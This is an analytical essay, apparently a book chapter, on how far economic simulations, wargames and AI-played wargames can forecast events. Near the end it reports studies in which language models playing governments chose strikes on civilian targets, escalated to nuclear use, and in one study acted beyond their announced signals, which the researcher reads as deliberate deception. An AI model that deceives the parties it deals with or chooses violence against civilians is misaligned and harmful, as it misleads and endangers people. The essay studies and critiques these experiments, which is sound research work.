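Since 2023, researchers have replaced the rules of thumb with language models. In *EconAgent* (2023), each agent has a job, savings and a memory of past months, and decides how much to work and spend. Ordinary code simulates the government, which collects taxes, and the central bank, which sets the interest rate. The paper reports that inflation and unemployment were more plausible than in simulations with hand-written rules.

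"Reasonably" is a judgement of face validity, and language models are trained on textbooks about inflation and unemployment. *Shachi* (2025) describes a rerun of the simulation with 100 agents over 240 months, using several language models in turn. Every model produced movements in output, prices and jobs, but the movements differed between models. A ministry would need real data to choose between the models.

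Newer designs aim to make agents more varied and less expensive to run. In *Empowering Economic Simulation Through Situation-Aware Llm-Driven Generative System* (2026), each agent keeps a fixed personal profile and decides at every step how willing it is to work and spend. *Scaling Multi-Agent Systems with Prospect-State Propagation* (2026) relies less on the language model by updating part of each agent's state with a formula based on *prospect theory*, which holds that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains. The agents' decisions may still inherit the language model's biases, according to the paper.

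The largest project, *S²-MAS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) from the University of Hong Kong, created 500 million synthetic households and trained a small language model, YN-mini, on 2.9 million survey answers about money. The model only picks from a list of options, and a separate program keeps the accounts, so no household can spend money it does not have.

Their tests measure accuracy on individual choices separately from accuracy on totals. On 240,458 survey answers that the model had not seen, YN-mini was right 74.6 per cent of the time. Always choosing the most common answer to each question scored 71.8 per cent, so the model removed about a tenth of the errors. General-purpose language models without this training all scored below 71.8 per cent. As with the simulated survey respondents described earlier, a model's accuracy is hard to judge without a simple baseline for comparison.

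To test aggregate forecasts, the researchers predicted the 2018 spending of 1,060 urban Chinese households, the year of an income-tax cut. A larger model, YN-master-9B, had the smallest average error per household of all the systems tested, but its forecast of average spending was 79,746 yuan, 19.7 per cent below the true figure of 99,301.

Both results can be true because a few households spend far more than the rest. Suppose nine households spend 60,000 yuan each and a tenth spends 460,000, so the average is 100,000. Guessing 60,000 for everyone gives an average error of 40,000, and guessing 100,000 gives an average error of 72,000. Guessing 60,000 is more accurate for individual households, but it makes the total 40 per cent too low, and a finance ministry needs the total to forecast sales tax.

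Most of the shortfall in the Hong Kong test came from the researchers' own figures for January to August, though, not from the AI model, which chose the spending only for September to December. For the first eight months, the researchers assumed that each household spent two-thirds of its earlier annual total. That came to 49,605 yuan on average, while two-thirds of the true annual figure would be about 66,200 yuan. If households spent evenly through the year, this difference accounts for roughly 16,600 of the missing 19,600 yuan.

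The simulated response to the tax cut is more troubling, because a ministry would want to know it. The cut gave the average household 221 yuan over the last three months of the year. Households simulated by YN-master-9B spent 904 yuan less because of it, while those simulated by a smaller sister model spent 503 yuan more, over twice what they had received. A conventional forward-looking calculation gave a more believable increase of 250 yuan. Part of the explanation may be that households chose what share of their cash to spend in steps of 1/32, so a household with 64,000 yuan could change its spending only in jumps of 2,000 yuan, about nine times the size of the tax cut. But the conventional calculation used the same steps.

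In another test, the researchers raised the price of a planned purchase, and the loan available for it, by 50%. Average spending rose by 17,148 yuan when the questions were in English and by 1,194 yuan when they were in Chinese. The researchers then ran an English version with 12 million simulated households in about four hours. None of the 2.4 million households headed by someone aged 65 or over bought anything under either condition. Li and colleagues say that this age pattern should be checked against real demand before anyone uses it for forecasting.

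### Signs of trouble

A ministry that commissions an economic simulation can spot some problems without reading the code, such as an elasticity taken from a different setting. Early trade modellers often used guesses that seemed reasonable, and GTAP's more careful estimates still assume that buyers in every country respond alike. The ministry should ask which country, period and kind of price change each important elasticity came from, and have the modeller rerun the forecast with that value halved and then doubled. Agreement between several models is only weak evidence that their forecast is right, because Kehoe found that the NAFTA models did similarly badly despite their different assumptions.

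Another is a model whose only test is a good fit to the calibration period. Adão and colleagues note that trade economists commonly give their models enough free parameters to match the data exactly, which leaves nothing to check. The modeller should be able to run the model on a different period, ideally one with a similar reform, and report the errors by industry or income group as well as in total.

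The third is the lack of a simple forecast for comparison, or the use of the wrong one. According to the summary of the Hong Kong study, YN-master-9B's error per household was 3.42 per cent smaller than the conventional forward-looking calculation's. A forecast that each household would spend the same as before also beat that calculation, and the AI model beat this much simpler forecast by 2.11 per cent.

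## Running a wargame and judging what it can foretell

A defence staff has even less to check its simulations against than a finance ministry does, because the war it is preparing for may never happen. Many staffs use *wargames*, exercises in which people play opposing sides and their decisions shape how a conflict unfolds. A wargame can involve a dozen people around a map or real ships.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, has published an unusually open account of a wargame. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) describes a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026, played 24 times. The US military also often runs wargames of a conflict with China but keeps the results secret. Analysts and organisers have said that China often wins them, according to The Washington Times (2023).

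### Making the game

The designers begin with a question, which limits what they can learn. CSIS wanted to know whether an invasion would succeed and what would decide it, so in every run China has already chosen to invade. The results therefore don't show how likely an invasion is.

The *scenario* sets the date, the forces on each side and the countries that take part. CSIS had a base scenario with the assumptions its designers thought most likely, groups of pessimistic and optimistic variations, a version in which Taiwan fights alone, and a very bleak one named Ragnarok. Army Times' *In think tank's Taiwan war game, US beats China at high cost* (2022), published while the games were under way, reported that the United States is heavily involved in every version except "Taiwan alone". China won when Taiwan fought alone. The designers decided before play began whether the United States would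 fight, which may be the most important question of all.

They also left out nuclear weapons. When CSIS later added them to a game about a war over Taiwan, three of the 15 runs ended in nuclear holocaust, according to the report republished by The Republic of Agora (2024).

The organizers then assign roles. CSIS recruited retired officers, think-tank experts and government officials, and seated them at maps of the Pacific and of Taiwan. No Chinese commander took part, so the runs depend on how outsiders think one would behave. If the players share a mistaken idea of Beijing's priorities, repeating the game with similar people will not correct it.

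The rules set what each side can do. The United States had bought thousands of long-range JASSM-ER missiles, but it was unclear whether they could hit a moving ship, so CSIS played some runs under each assumption.

*Adjudication* is the procedure for deciding the consequences of players' moves. In free adjudication, an umpire decides. This is quick and works for unexpected moves, but another umpire might rule differently, and a junior umpire may hesitate to rule against a senior officer. Rigid adjudication uses written rules, tables and dice. Anyone can inspect and repeat the procedure, but it works badly for unexpected moves. A computer can apply far more rules, though players may be unable to see why they lost.

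CSIS relied mainly on written rules based on past campaigns and weapons data, but such rules still contain guesses. Suppose an invasion fleet has 90 landing ships, each crosses the strait once a day, and under the rules 5 per cent sink on each crossing. After two weeks, 44 are left. If the loss rate is 10 per cent, 21 are left, and the troops ashore may run out of ammunition. Nobody has attempted such a landing against modern missiles, so past battles cannot show which rate is right.

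Running a wargame many times separates the effects of luck and individual players from the effects of its assumptions, but most staffs don't have the resources for enough runs. Three Chinese defeats in three runs are not conclusive, because that would happen about one time in 20 even if the chance of a defeat under those rules were only 37 per cent. Replacing the players with AI models makes repetition cheap, which is one reason defence researchers are trying it.

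In the last step, the designers analyse the game by comparing runs that differ in one assumption and asking players why they acted as they did. The results of CSIS's 24 runs ranged from a quick Chinese defeat through a long stalemate to a Chinese victory, according to Responsible Statecraft's *War with China over Taiwan won't end well for anyone* (2023). In most scenarios the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion, but CSIS's summary puts American and allied losses at tens of thousands of troops, hundreds of aircraft and dozens of ships. Cancian and colleagues concluded that the defence depends on Taiwan's army holding its ground, American forces joining the fight quickly and using bases in Japan, and a large stock of long-range anti-ship missiles.

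The outcome of "most" runs depends on how often the designers chose to play each scenario. If they had played "Taiwan alone" 20 times, China would probably have won most of the runs. Comparing scenarios is therefore more informative than looking at the total. For a reader who thinks Japan would refuse the use of its bases, only the runs that assume so are relevant.

Design had an even clearer effect on CSIS's later games about a blockade of Taiwan. *Lights Out?* (CSIS, 2025) reports 26 runs and warns that a blockade creates pressures to escalate that are hard to contain. But the designers chose the starting points of 21 runs from a grid of Chinese and American escalation levels, which ranged from a blockade without military force to a wider war. Those runs can show how a blockade might go at a given level of violence, but they are much weaker evidence of how likely governments are to reach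 that level.

Assumptions may also explain why different teams' results have shifted over time. A review of twelve Taiwan wargames on the naval affairs site CIMSEC found that those before 2018 tended to end well for the United States and Taiwan, though with heavy losses. The seven from 2018 to February 2022 produced one victory for the defenders, four defeats and two stalemates. The two played after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine leaned towards the defenders again. China's growing forces could account for the earlier shift. The balance of forces around Taiwan had hardly changed by the time of the later one, so it owes more to what designers had just learned about invasions from the war in Ukraine.

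### Five famous precedents

People who defend wargames as a guide to the future most often cite the US Naval War College, where officers played more than 300 games between the world wars, many of them simulating a war with Japan. In early games the fleet often sailed straight across the Pacific to fight one great battle, and players found that it arrived weakened and far from any repair yard. This helped persuade planners to advance more slowly and seize islands for bases on the way, as the navy later did.

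Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, wrote after the war that only the kamikaze attacks had come as a surprise, but the raid on Pearl Harbor and the range of Japan's torpedoes also surprised the navy. Many of the prewar games had also centred on duels between battleships, whereas aircraft carriers and submarines did much more to win the war.

In the summer of 1941 the Total War Research Institute, a government body in Tokyo, had young officials and officers act as a cabinet deciding whether to fight the United States. They concluded that Japan would win the early battles, run short of oil and shipping, and lose a long war. They presented this to the real government in August, and the war minister, Hideki Tojo, replied that wars do not go according to plan. The war went much as they had expected, but anyone who compared the two countries' oil and steel could have reached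 the same conclusion without a game.

In May 1942 Japanese officers rehearsed their attack on Midway, an American-held island, in a wargame. An umpire rolled dice for an American air raid and announced nine hits, which sank two Japanese carriers. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki cut the hits to three, so only one carrier sank, and that carrier was back in play when the officers gamed the next operation. Japan lost four carriers in the actual battle a month later.

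The episode is less clear-cut than it sounds, and the account comes from a memoir co-written by that umpire, Masatake Okumiya. Land-based bombers made the raid in the game, but in the real battle the planes based on Midway did not hit any carriers. Planes from American carriers did the damage. Ugaki's ruling on the land-based bombers was therefore closer to what happened than the dice were. His bigger mistake was to carry on without asking what would happen if the enemy caught his carriers while their own planes were away.

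The US Joint Chiefs of Staff ran two wargames about Vietnam, known as the Sigma games, in April and September 1964. The September players included the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, and the head of the air force, Curtis LeMay. The American side bombed North Vietnam, the side playing Hanoi sent more troops south, and the Americans had to choose between a ground war and retreat. The government still began sustained bombing in March 1965, and it had more than half a million troops in Vietnam by 1968. The games' organisers and players had again supplied the crucial assumption, that bombing would not break Hanoi's will. They were right, but LeMay disagreed, and the game could not be used to prove him wrong because its outcome depended on that assumption.

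Millennium Challenge 2002 was a $250 million American exercise that combined computer simulation with live forces. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy, a fictional state in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle so that the Americans could not intercept them, then attacked with a mass of missiles and small boats. The computer recorded 16 American warships sunk. The organisers refloated them and restricted what Van Riper could do, for example by making him switch on radars that the Americans could destroy. He stepped down in protest.

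The organisers had reason to restart because thousands of troops were waiting to practise the landings that came next. But they had advertised the exercise as a test of new ways of fighting, and according to the later official report, their restrictions had scripted the ending. Some of Van Riper's success may have come from flaws in the simulation, such as how it placed and defended the ships. The scenario was invented, so there is no real battle to compare with the result.

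### What a list of hits leaves out

Calculating how accurately wargames predict events would require a count of all their predictions, including the wrong ones, and nobody has one. Suppose defence staffs played 2,000 games in the twentieth century and each produced one striking warning with a 2 per cent chance of coming true by luck. About 40 games would look prophetic, and historians would write about those while few people remembered the rest.

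Most games also produce several possible outcomes, so people can later pick the one that fits what happened. If China invades Taiwan, at least one of CSIS's 24 runs will probably resemble the result, whether the invasion succeeds or fails. That run will count as a successful prediction only if CSIS had said beforehand that it was the most likely one. Counting the warnings that leaders were wrong to ignore doesn't show how well games predict either, since leaders may have been right to ignore many others.

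### Green's experiments

Kesten Green, co-author of the review of simple and complex forecasts described earlier, also began with a story of a successful prediction. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) describes how executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand power company, played the managers of rival firms before a new electricity market opened. The rivals in the role-play behaved so differently from what the executives expected that the executives ignored the exercise. One manager later said that it had foretold the future.

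Green then tested the method on real conflicts, with names and details disguised. He gave three kinds of forecaster the same written description of each conflict and asked them to choose the actual decision from a short list. Some were students who used their judgement alone. Others were members of game theory societies, experts in the mathematics of strategic choice. The rest, also mostly students, acted out the conflict. Each read a role before reading about the dispute, put on a name badge and negotiated in character, typically for 30 to 60 minutes, in groups that averaged six people. The group's decision counted as its forecast.

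*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added three new cases to five of the original six. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts.

| Conflict | Guessing | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
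| Selling appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Takeover of a telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment in new steel plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria dispute river water, 1975 | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The role-players did best in all eight conflicts, which would happen by chance only about once in 256 times if they and the game theorists were equally good. When Green took the most common answer for each conflict, the role-playing groups' answer was right in seven of the eight and the game theorists' in three.

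Other comparisons support this. Green's *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* reports that 106 forecasts by experts were little better than 169 by novices, and that neither group did much better than guessing. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, found that people who systematically compared a conflict with similar past ones were right 45 per cent of the time. In *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) asked naval postgraduates and other students to think hard about how each side would see the conflict, without acting it out. This did not improve their accuracy. The benefit of acting out a conflict seems to come from the interaction, perhaps because one person finds it hard to work out how several people will respond to one another.

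Green's game theorists were unpaid, spent about 40 minutes on each case in the 2002 study, and often gave little sign of using formal game theory, so they could object that the test conditions were poor. Only 21 of the 558 people Green approached sent in forecasts. But those who spent longer or had more experience were no more accurate, and participants could skip cases they disliked, which should have helped them. J. Scott Armstrong argues in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* that the study's biases favoured game theory, so the true advantage of role-playing is probably larger. He has a stake in the result, since 119 of the 158 role-play forecasts in the 2002 study came from his own earlier research.

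In 2005 Green dropped one of the original cases, in which a drug company's board decided what to do about a harmful product, because the board did not negotiate with anyone. That is a fair reason, but the game theorists had beaten the role-players on that case by 84 per cent to 76, so leaving it out lowered the game theorists' average. With the case put back, the role-players still lead across all nine conflicts by 63 per cent to 37.

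A more serious weakness is that most of the lists of possible decisions were drawn up after the conflicts had ended. Someone who knows the outcome will include it, but a planner facing a live crisis may leave out what actually happens. Green himself calls for tests on unresolved conflicts.

The sample is also mostly about pay and business. The only conflict between governments is the water dispute, which 9 of 10 role-playing groups and 6 of 8 game theorists predicted correctly. With so few forecasts, chance could easily explain the difference. Students can imitate a pay negotiation more easily than a president deciding whether to risk nuclear war, and no group had to work out who would win a battle. Green's results therefore support games like Sigma, where the question is how another government will respond, much more than they support CSIS's estimates of ships lost.

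They also suggest a cheaper design. Green estimates that ten role-plays of one conflict would take the equivalent of about 50 hours of an expert's time, 40 of them for writing the description. A staff with the budget for one large game with senior officers could first run ten small ones with students and see whether the results agree.

### A model that bargains

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University, uses equations in place of players. For each party to a dispute, experts estimate the outcome it is asking for, its influence, and its *salience*, meaning how much it cares about the issue. An early example concerned how many years European governments would wait before applying emission standards to medium-sized cars. Germany wanted 4 years and Britain 10. A simple forecast is the average position, weighted by influence and salience:

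forecast = sum of (influence × salience × position) / sum of (influence × salience)

For the ten governments this gives 7.4 years. The governments actually settled on 8.83.

The model adds bargaining to this. For every pair of parties, it calculates whether one would gain by challenging the other:

value of a challenge = s × [P × win + (1 − P) × lose] + (1 − s) × win

Here s is the other party's salience, used as the chance that it resists, and P is the challenger's chance of winning if it does. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0, s is 0.7 and P is 0.6. The challenge is then worth 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3, or 0.72. If leaving the other party alone is worth only 0.6, the model has the challenger go ahead. The two then clash, compromise or give way. Their positions shift, and the model repeats the process. For the emission standards, it predicted 8.35 years, or 9.05 if the talks dragged on.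 Both predictions were closer to the actual outcome than the weighted average was.

The model's reputation rests largely on reports of its use at the CIA. Stanley Feder, a former analyst there, says in an article from the Hoover Institution that the agency tested it on scores of issues before the events happened and found it 90 per cent accurate. He told Science News, in *Mathematical Fortune-Telling*, that he had used it well over a thousand times and that it was always right when it disagreed with the experts.

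Bueno de Mesquita (2011), in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*, concedes that the meaning of the model's reported 90 per cent accuracy is unclear, because most of the assessments do not explain how they measured it. Green had pointed out that the government analysts who supplied the model's data were also right about 90 per cent of the time. Bueno de Mesquita replies that this ignores precision. In Feder's assessment, the model was exactly right in about 60 per cent of cases, twice as often as the experts. That is a real advantage, and the forecasts were made in advance, which is rare in this field. But outsiders cannot check the secret cases or how strictly Feder judged an exact hit.

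Tests on public data gave less favorable results. Bueno de Mesquita's paper compares how well his original model, a newer one and the weighted average predicted European Union decisions. The figures are average errors on a scale of 0 to 100, with every government given equal influence.

| Method | 162 issues | 37 issues with no existing policy | 9 issues with fuller data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30.2 | 29.4 | 21.5 |
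| New model | 22.8 | 16.9 | 8.9 |
| Weighted average | 22.5 | 19.4 | 11.8 |

Bueno de Mesquita argues that the EU is a poor test because its members cooperate and trade favours, whereas he designed his models for disputes where parties can threaten one another. He expected the 37 issues with no existing policy to be closer to that kind of dispute. The new model beat the average on those issues, but the original model, which the CIA had praised, was still 10 points worse. The new model's best result is promising but needs a larger test, because it comes from the only nine issues with data on how willing each party was to compromise.

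Three Australian defence scientists, Scholz, Calbert and Smith, tried to rebuild Bueno de Mesquita's original model from his publications, because his former firm owns the code. *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model* reports that their version roughly reproduced most of his published results for the emission standards but gave wildly different answers for a second published example. Their reconstruction may contain mistakes, but they had to guess at several steps that he had not explained.

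Scholz and colleagues also found the rebuilt model unstable. One of its inputs is the probability that a party left alone will stay where it is. Nobody measures this, and Bueno de Mesquita had used both 0.5 and 1. Switching between these values moved some countries from expecting to win a confrontation to expecting to lose it. The forecast also depended on when the program stopped. The first round gave 8.4 years, the next four gave 9.9, and the rounds after that gave 7.4, 8.8 and 9.6. An analyst who already knew the answer was 8.83 could find a round that matched it. They concluded that adopting the model would be premature.

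### If the purpose is not prediction

Many professional wargamers would say that all this misses the point, because a game exists to expose decisions and assumptions. The economist Thomas Schelling, who ran crisis games for American officials, observed that nobody can list the things that would never occur to him. An opponent can think of them for him. Van Riper's motorcycles, for example, taught the Americans something about their reliance on intercepted messages, whether or not any real enemy would copy him.

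This is a reasonable defence, but reports on wargames often go further. CSIS's summary says that the United States needs to strengthen deterrence immediately, and the full report recommends buying more anti-ship missiles. That recommendation assumes that the missiles would change the result of a real war, which is a conditional forecast. If the game had only exposed an assumption, the conclusion would be that the outcome seems to depend on missiles that can hit moving ships, and the next step would be to test them at sea.

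The claim that wargames expose weaknesses in a plan also needs evidence. Players usually come away impressed, but that is only face validity. A defence staff could test the claim by giving the same plan to 20 teams of officers. Ten teams, chosen at random, would play a wargame, while the other 10 spent the same time reading and arguing about the plan. Each team would then list the plan's weaknesses, and specialists who did not know which teams had played would judge which weaknesses were real. If the teams that played found no more real weaknesses than the others, the staff could save the cost of the game.

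Officials can do a smaller version of this at any game. Before play starts, each writes down what they would do in the crisis, what they expect the other side to do, and which result would change their mind. They answer again afterwards. If Bundy and LeMay had done this in September 1964, the Joint Chiefs would at least have known whether Sigma had changed either man's mind about bombing.

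## Using AI models as players in a wargame

Most defence staffs lack the resources to play a wargame many times. A language model can play through a short exercise in under a minute, so these staffs hope to use AI to run far more games and vary them more. A model can write the scenario, adjudicate the moves, advise the players, or play a side. It already saves time on writing scenarios and adjudicating moves. There is little evidence that a model playing a government behaves as that government would.

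The Pentagon has funded this work since at least March 2025, when it hired Scale AI to build Thunderforge, a planning system for American commands in Europe and Asia. The Pentagon's description of the system, quoted in Defense One's *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia* (2025), includes "interactive agent-based wargaming". A strategy memo of 9 January 2026, summarised in Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), centres on seven projects. One of them, Ender's Foundry, is meant to speed up AI-enabled simulation and keep the United States ahead of adversaries who use AI, according to the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War. GenWar, a laboratory due to open at Johns Hopkins University in 2026, plans to have AI agents play staff advisers and enemy leaders, Army Times reported. These announcements describe aims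 and are not evidence that the systems work.

### Writing scenarios and adjudicating

Snow Globe, a free program from the research group IQT Labs, can do all four jobs. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes how it works. Each player is a language model with a short written persona. The program sends it the history of the game so far and asks what it does next, and the model can answer with any action it can describe. Another AI agent, the umpire, receives every player's plan and is prompted to combine them into a story of the next month. Adding the words "Include unexpected consequences" to that prompt produced events that no player had ordered, such as riots.

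A human can take over any of these roles. The AI umpire's most common faults were repeating itself from one move to the next and inventing plans the players had not made. Hogan and Brennen did not compare its rulings with those of human umpires.

The US Army War College gave the model a smaller role. Spahr, Mandle and Stinchfield described its trial in September 2025 in the college's journal, War Room. Over three days, student teams played out a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, handing in written plans of 5 to 10 pages each turn. The teachers fed both teams' plans to a commercial chatbot, which pointed out where they clashed, suggested an outcome and drafted the next intelligence report. When the plans led to a large battle, the teachers decided who won and the chatbot estimated the losses. In one report, a landing force had lost about 70 per cent of two brigades.

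The chatbot produced the 70 per cent figure without a combat model, using a list of each side's units to fit a result the teachers had already chosen. This is acceptable in training, but an analyst who later found the report might think the figure had been calculated. The teachers also had to correct invented details by hand.

In this first trial, the teachers did not tell the chatbot how to judge the plans. It judged them on risk, how well they combined different kinds of forces, and their use of allies. Spahr and colleagues note that these criteria generally mirror the curriculum, and the teachers had loaded course material into the chatbot, so a plan that echoed the course might have beaten a better one that did not. Spahr and colleagues called the results "universally positive" but did not measure whether students learned more than in the older game with strict rules.

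Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that AI cut adjudication from hours to minutes in Air Force exercises. The U.S. Army's *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* reports that instructors at the college built an AI-enabled wargame in a little over a week at no cost. A staff can easily check the quality of the AI's rulings by submitting the same two plans ten times, counting how often the winner changes, and then asking several experienced umpires to judge the same plans.

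### Advising the players

There is less evidence on AI advisers. Panda, a nuclear policy researcher, and Reddie, a wargaming expert, argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) that models could help players think through an adversary's likely responses and find patterns in hundreds of pages of debriefing notes. Both ideas are sensible and leave the decisions to people, but Panda and Reddie offer them as professional judgements, not test results. *From Strategy to Code*, from NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, describes a trial of all four jobs in one wargame, which would allow a staff to compare them directly.

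An AI adviser's recommendations may depend heavily on which company's model a military staff uses. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in which models played governments and chose military targets. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. These models were making decisions rather than advising a commander, and newer ones may behave differently.

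### Comparing AI players with people

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared AI players with experts. The experts were 214 people with experience in the armed forces, intelligence, government or academia, divided into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president in a fictional 2026 crisis in which many small Chinese militia boats were near an American aircraft carrier off Taiwan. In the first move, the team set rules for using a new AI-controlled weapon. By the second, the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the team recommended a response. Teams had 21 possible actions across the two moves.

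The researchers then had three OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024 simulate whole teams of six, with 80 games for each set-up. For each of 21 actions, they tested whether the simulated teams chose it about as often as the human teams. They found no significant difference on 16 actions for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more advanced models resembled the experts less.

Even these matches are weaker evidence than they seem. With samples of this size, if half the human teams chose an action, the share of simulated teams choosing it would have to differ by roughly 18 percentage points for the difference to be significant. The count also gives equal weight to every action, from gathering intelligence to opening fire. All three models were more likely than the experts to choose to hold fire unless fired upon, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely to let the AI weapon pick targets.

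Unlike real players, the simulated ones made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the prompt told them to debate. The researchers called this pattern "farcical harmony". When the model wrote out a longer discussion before choosing, the teams took more actions and more aggressive ones.

The players' assigned personalities made almost no difference. The researchers described every member of some teams as a strict pacifist and every member of others as an aggressive sociopath, and found no significant change in either move. A staff comparing a cautious cabinet with a reckless one would have seen much the same results from both.

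Snow Globe's players did respond to their personas. Hogan and Brennen invented two countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, that both wanted the same province, and ran each pairing of leaders 20 times. War broke out once when both leaders were doves, 4 times when one was a hawk and 14 times when both were. But Hogan and Brennen had instructed the doves to avoid war at all costs and the hawks to pursue their goals even if that meant starting one, so the test shows that the model followed an instruction about war. Lamparth and colleagues described a character and left the model to work out how such a person would act, which is much closer to what a simulation of a real leader requires. The studies also used different models and rules, which may explain part of the difference in their results.

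*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Mistral 3 and Qwen 3.5-Plus. The human players were MBA students in four exercises, about the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and an American wildfire. Each group of students played one government or organisation. In each round it chose one economic, one security and one political action, from lists of three to six options. The wildfire exercise had one round and the others had two.

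| Share of choices identical to the students' | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

Choosing at random from lists of three to six options would match the students' choices 17 to 33 per cent of the time. Four models clearly did better than that in the first round, but none did in the second.

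The researchers conclude that models diverge from people as a crisis develops, but the set-up suggests a simpler reason for the difference. The students heard and discussed the results of the first round before choosing again, while each model had to choose its moves for both rounds in a single reply, without knowing what the other side had done. A fairer test would have given the models the first round's results before the second.

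The study also does not measure how often two groups of students would agree. The exercises had 22 roles with three choices each, or 66 first-round choices, and the comparison covers 63, so most questions apparently had only one human answer. If a second group would have matched the first only 55 per cent of the time, Gemini's 54 per cent would be nearly as good as possible. A match with MBA students is also weak evidence about what ministers would do.

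### Three models in a nuclear crisis

Headlines in 2026 about AI models launching nuclear weapons came from *AI Arms and Influence*, a study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had more warheads and the other had a larger army. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

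On every turn, a model assessed the situation and then forecast its rival's next move. It then announced an action as a signal and privately chose its real action, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender through border raids and nuclear alerts to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side made a nuclear threat or raised a nuclear alert in every game. At least one side escalated to limited nuclear use or beyond in 95 per cent of games, and to threatening major cities or beyond in 76 per cent. The 95 per cent figure may slightly overstate how often nuclear weapons were used, because two of the options above limited use are threats.

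A side reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases came from a rule that simulates accidents. When a model picks a nuclear-level action, the program sometimes replaces it with one up to three steps higher. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one case and several limited nuclear strikes in the other, and the program raised both to all-out war.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
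|---|---|---|---|
| Reached limited nuclear use or beyond | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached threats against cities or beyond | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Action matched its signal | 72% | 50% | 75% |
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

(The wins leave out the games in which a model played itself.)

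Claude's actions usually matched its signals at low levels of conflict, but at higher levels it went further than it had announced 60 to 70 per cent of the time. Payne interprets this as deliberate deception. The models' written reasoning often supports him, though he acknowledges that the stated reasons may not have produced the choices. Nuclear threats seldom worked, with the other side backing down after only a quarter of 268 nuclear-level moves.

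GPT-5.2 escalated further in games with a deadline. In games without one, it typically went no further than moving nuclear weapons forward, and it crossed the line into nuclear use in 17 per cent of its appearances. In games with a limit of 12 to 20 turns, it crossed that line every time.

But the games with deadlines also had more extreme scenarios. One briefing said that the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated would face annihilation. Another mentioned the taboo against nuclear weapons and then said that "all options must be considered". Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. Playing each scenario with and without a time limit would separate the two.

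The scoring also rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A threat against cities counted for no more than a milder nuclear threat until one side had used a nuclear weapon, so the first use made later threats more valuable. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but the scoring had no separate penalty for dead civilians or lost allies.

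Giving ground was usually a way to lose in this game, which helps to explain Payne's most alarming result, that no model chose any of the eight options that gave ground. The study had no human players, so it cannot show that people would have behaved differently under the same rules. An obvious next step would be to have 20 teams of officers play the same scenarios.

The differences between the models are better evidence, because all three played by the same rules. In a scenario about keeping allies' trust, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. When Claude played Gemini in the same scenario, the game escalated to threats against cities and ended after 16 turns. Still, the evidence for GPT-5.2's reversal under deadlines comes from only 12 games against other models, and newer models have since replaced all three.

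Panda and Reddie say that games like Payne's provide data on language models, not on the people who would make decisions in a nuclear war. They think the models escalate partly because of the text they were trained on. Strategists have written far more about threats and resolve than about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons.

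This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Solopova and colleagues found that ChatGPT 5.2 and the other five models mostly justified their choices by stability and cooperation, and the version of GPT-5.2 that Payne used was presumably trained on much the same books. Much of the difference between the two results probably comes from the games, since the students' exercises offered lists of sanctions, summits and patrols and had no territory to win.

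### How much the instructions matter

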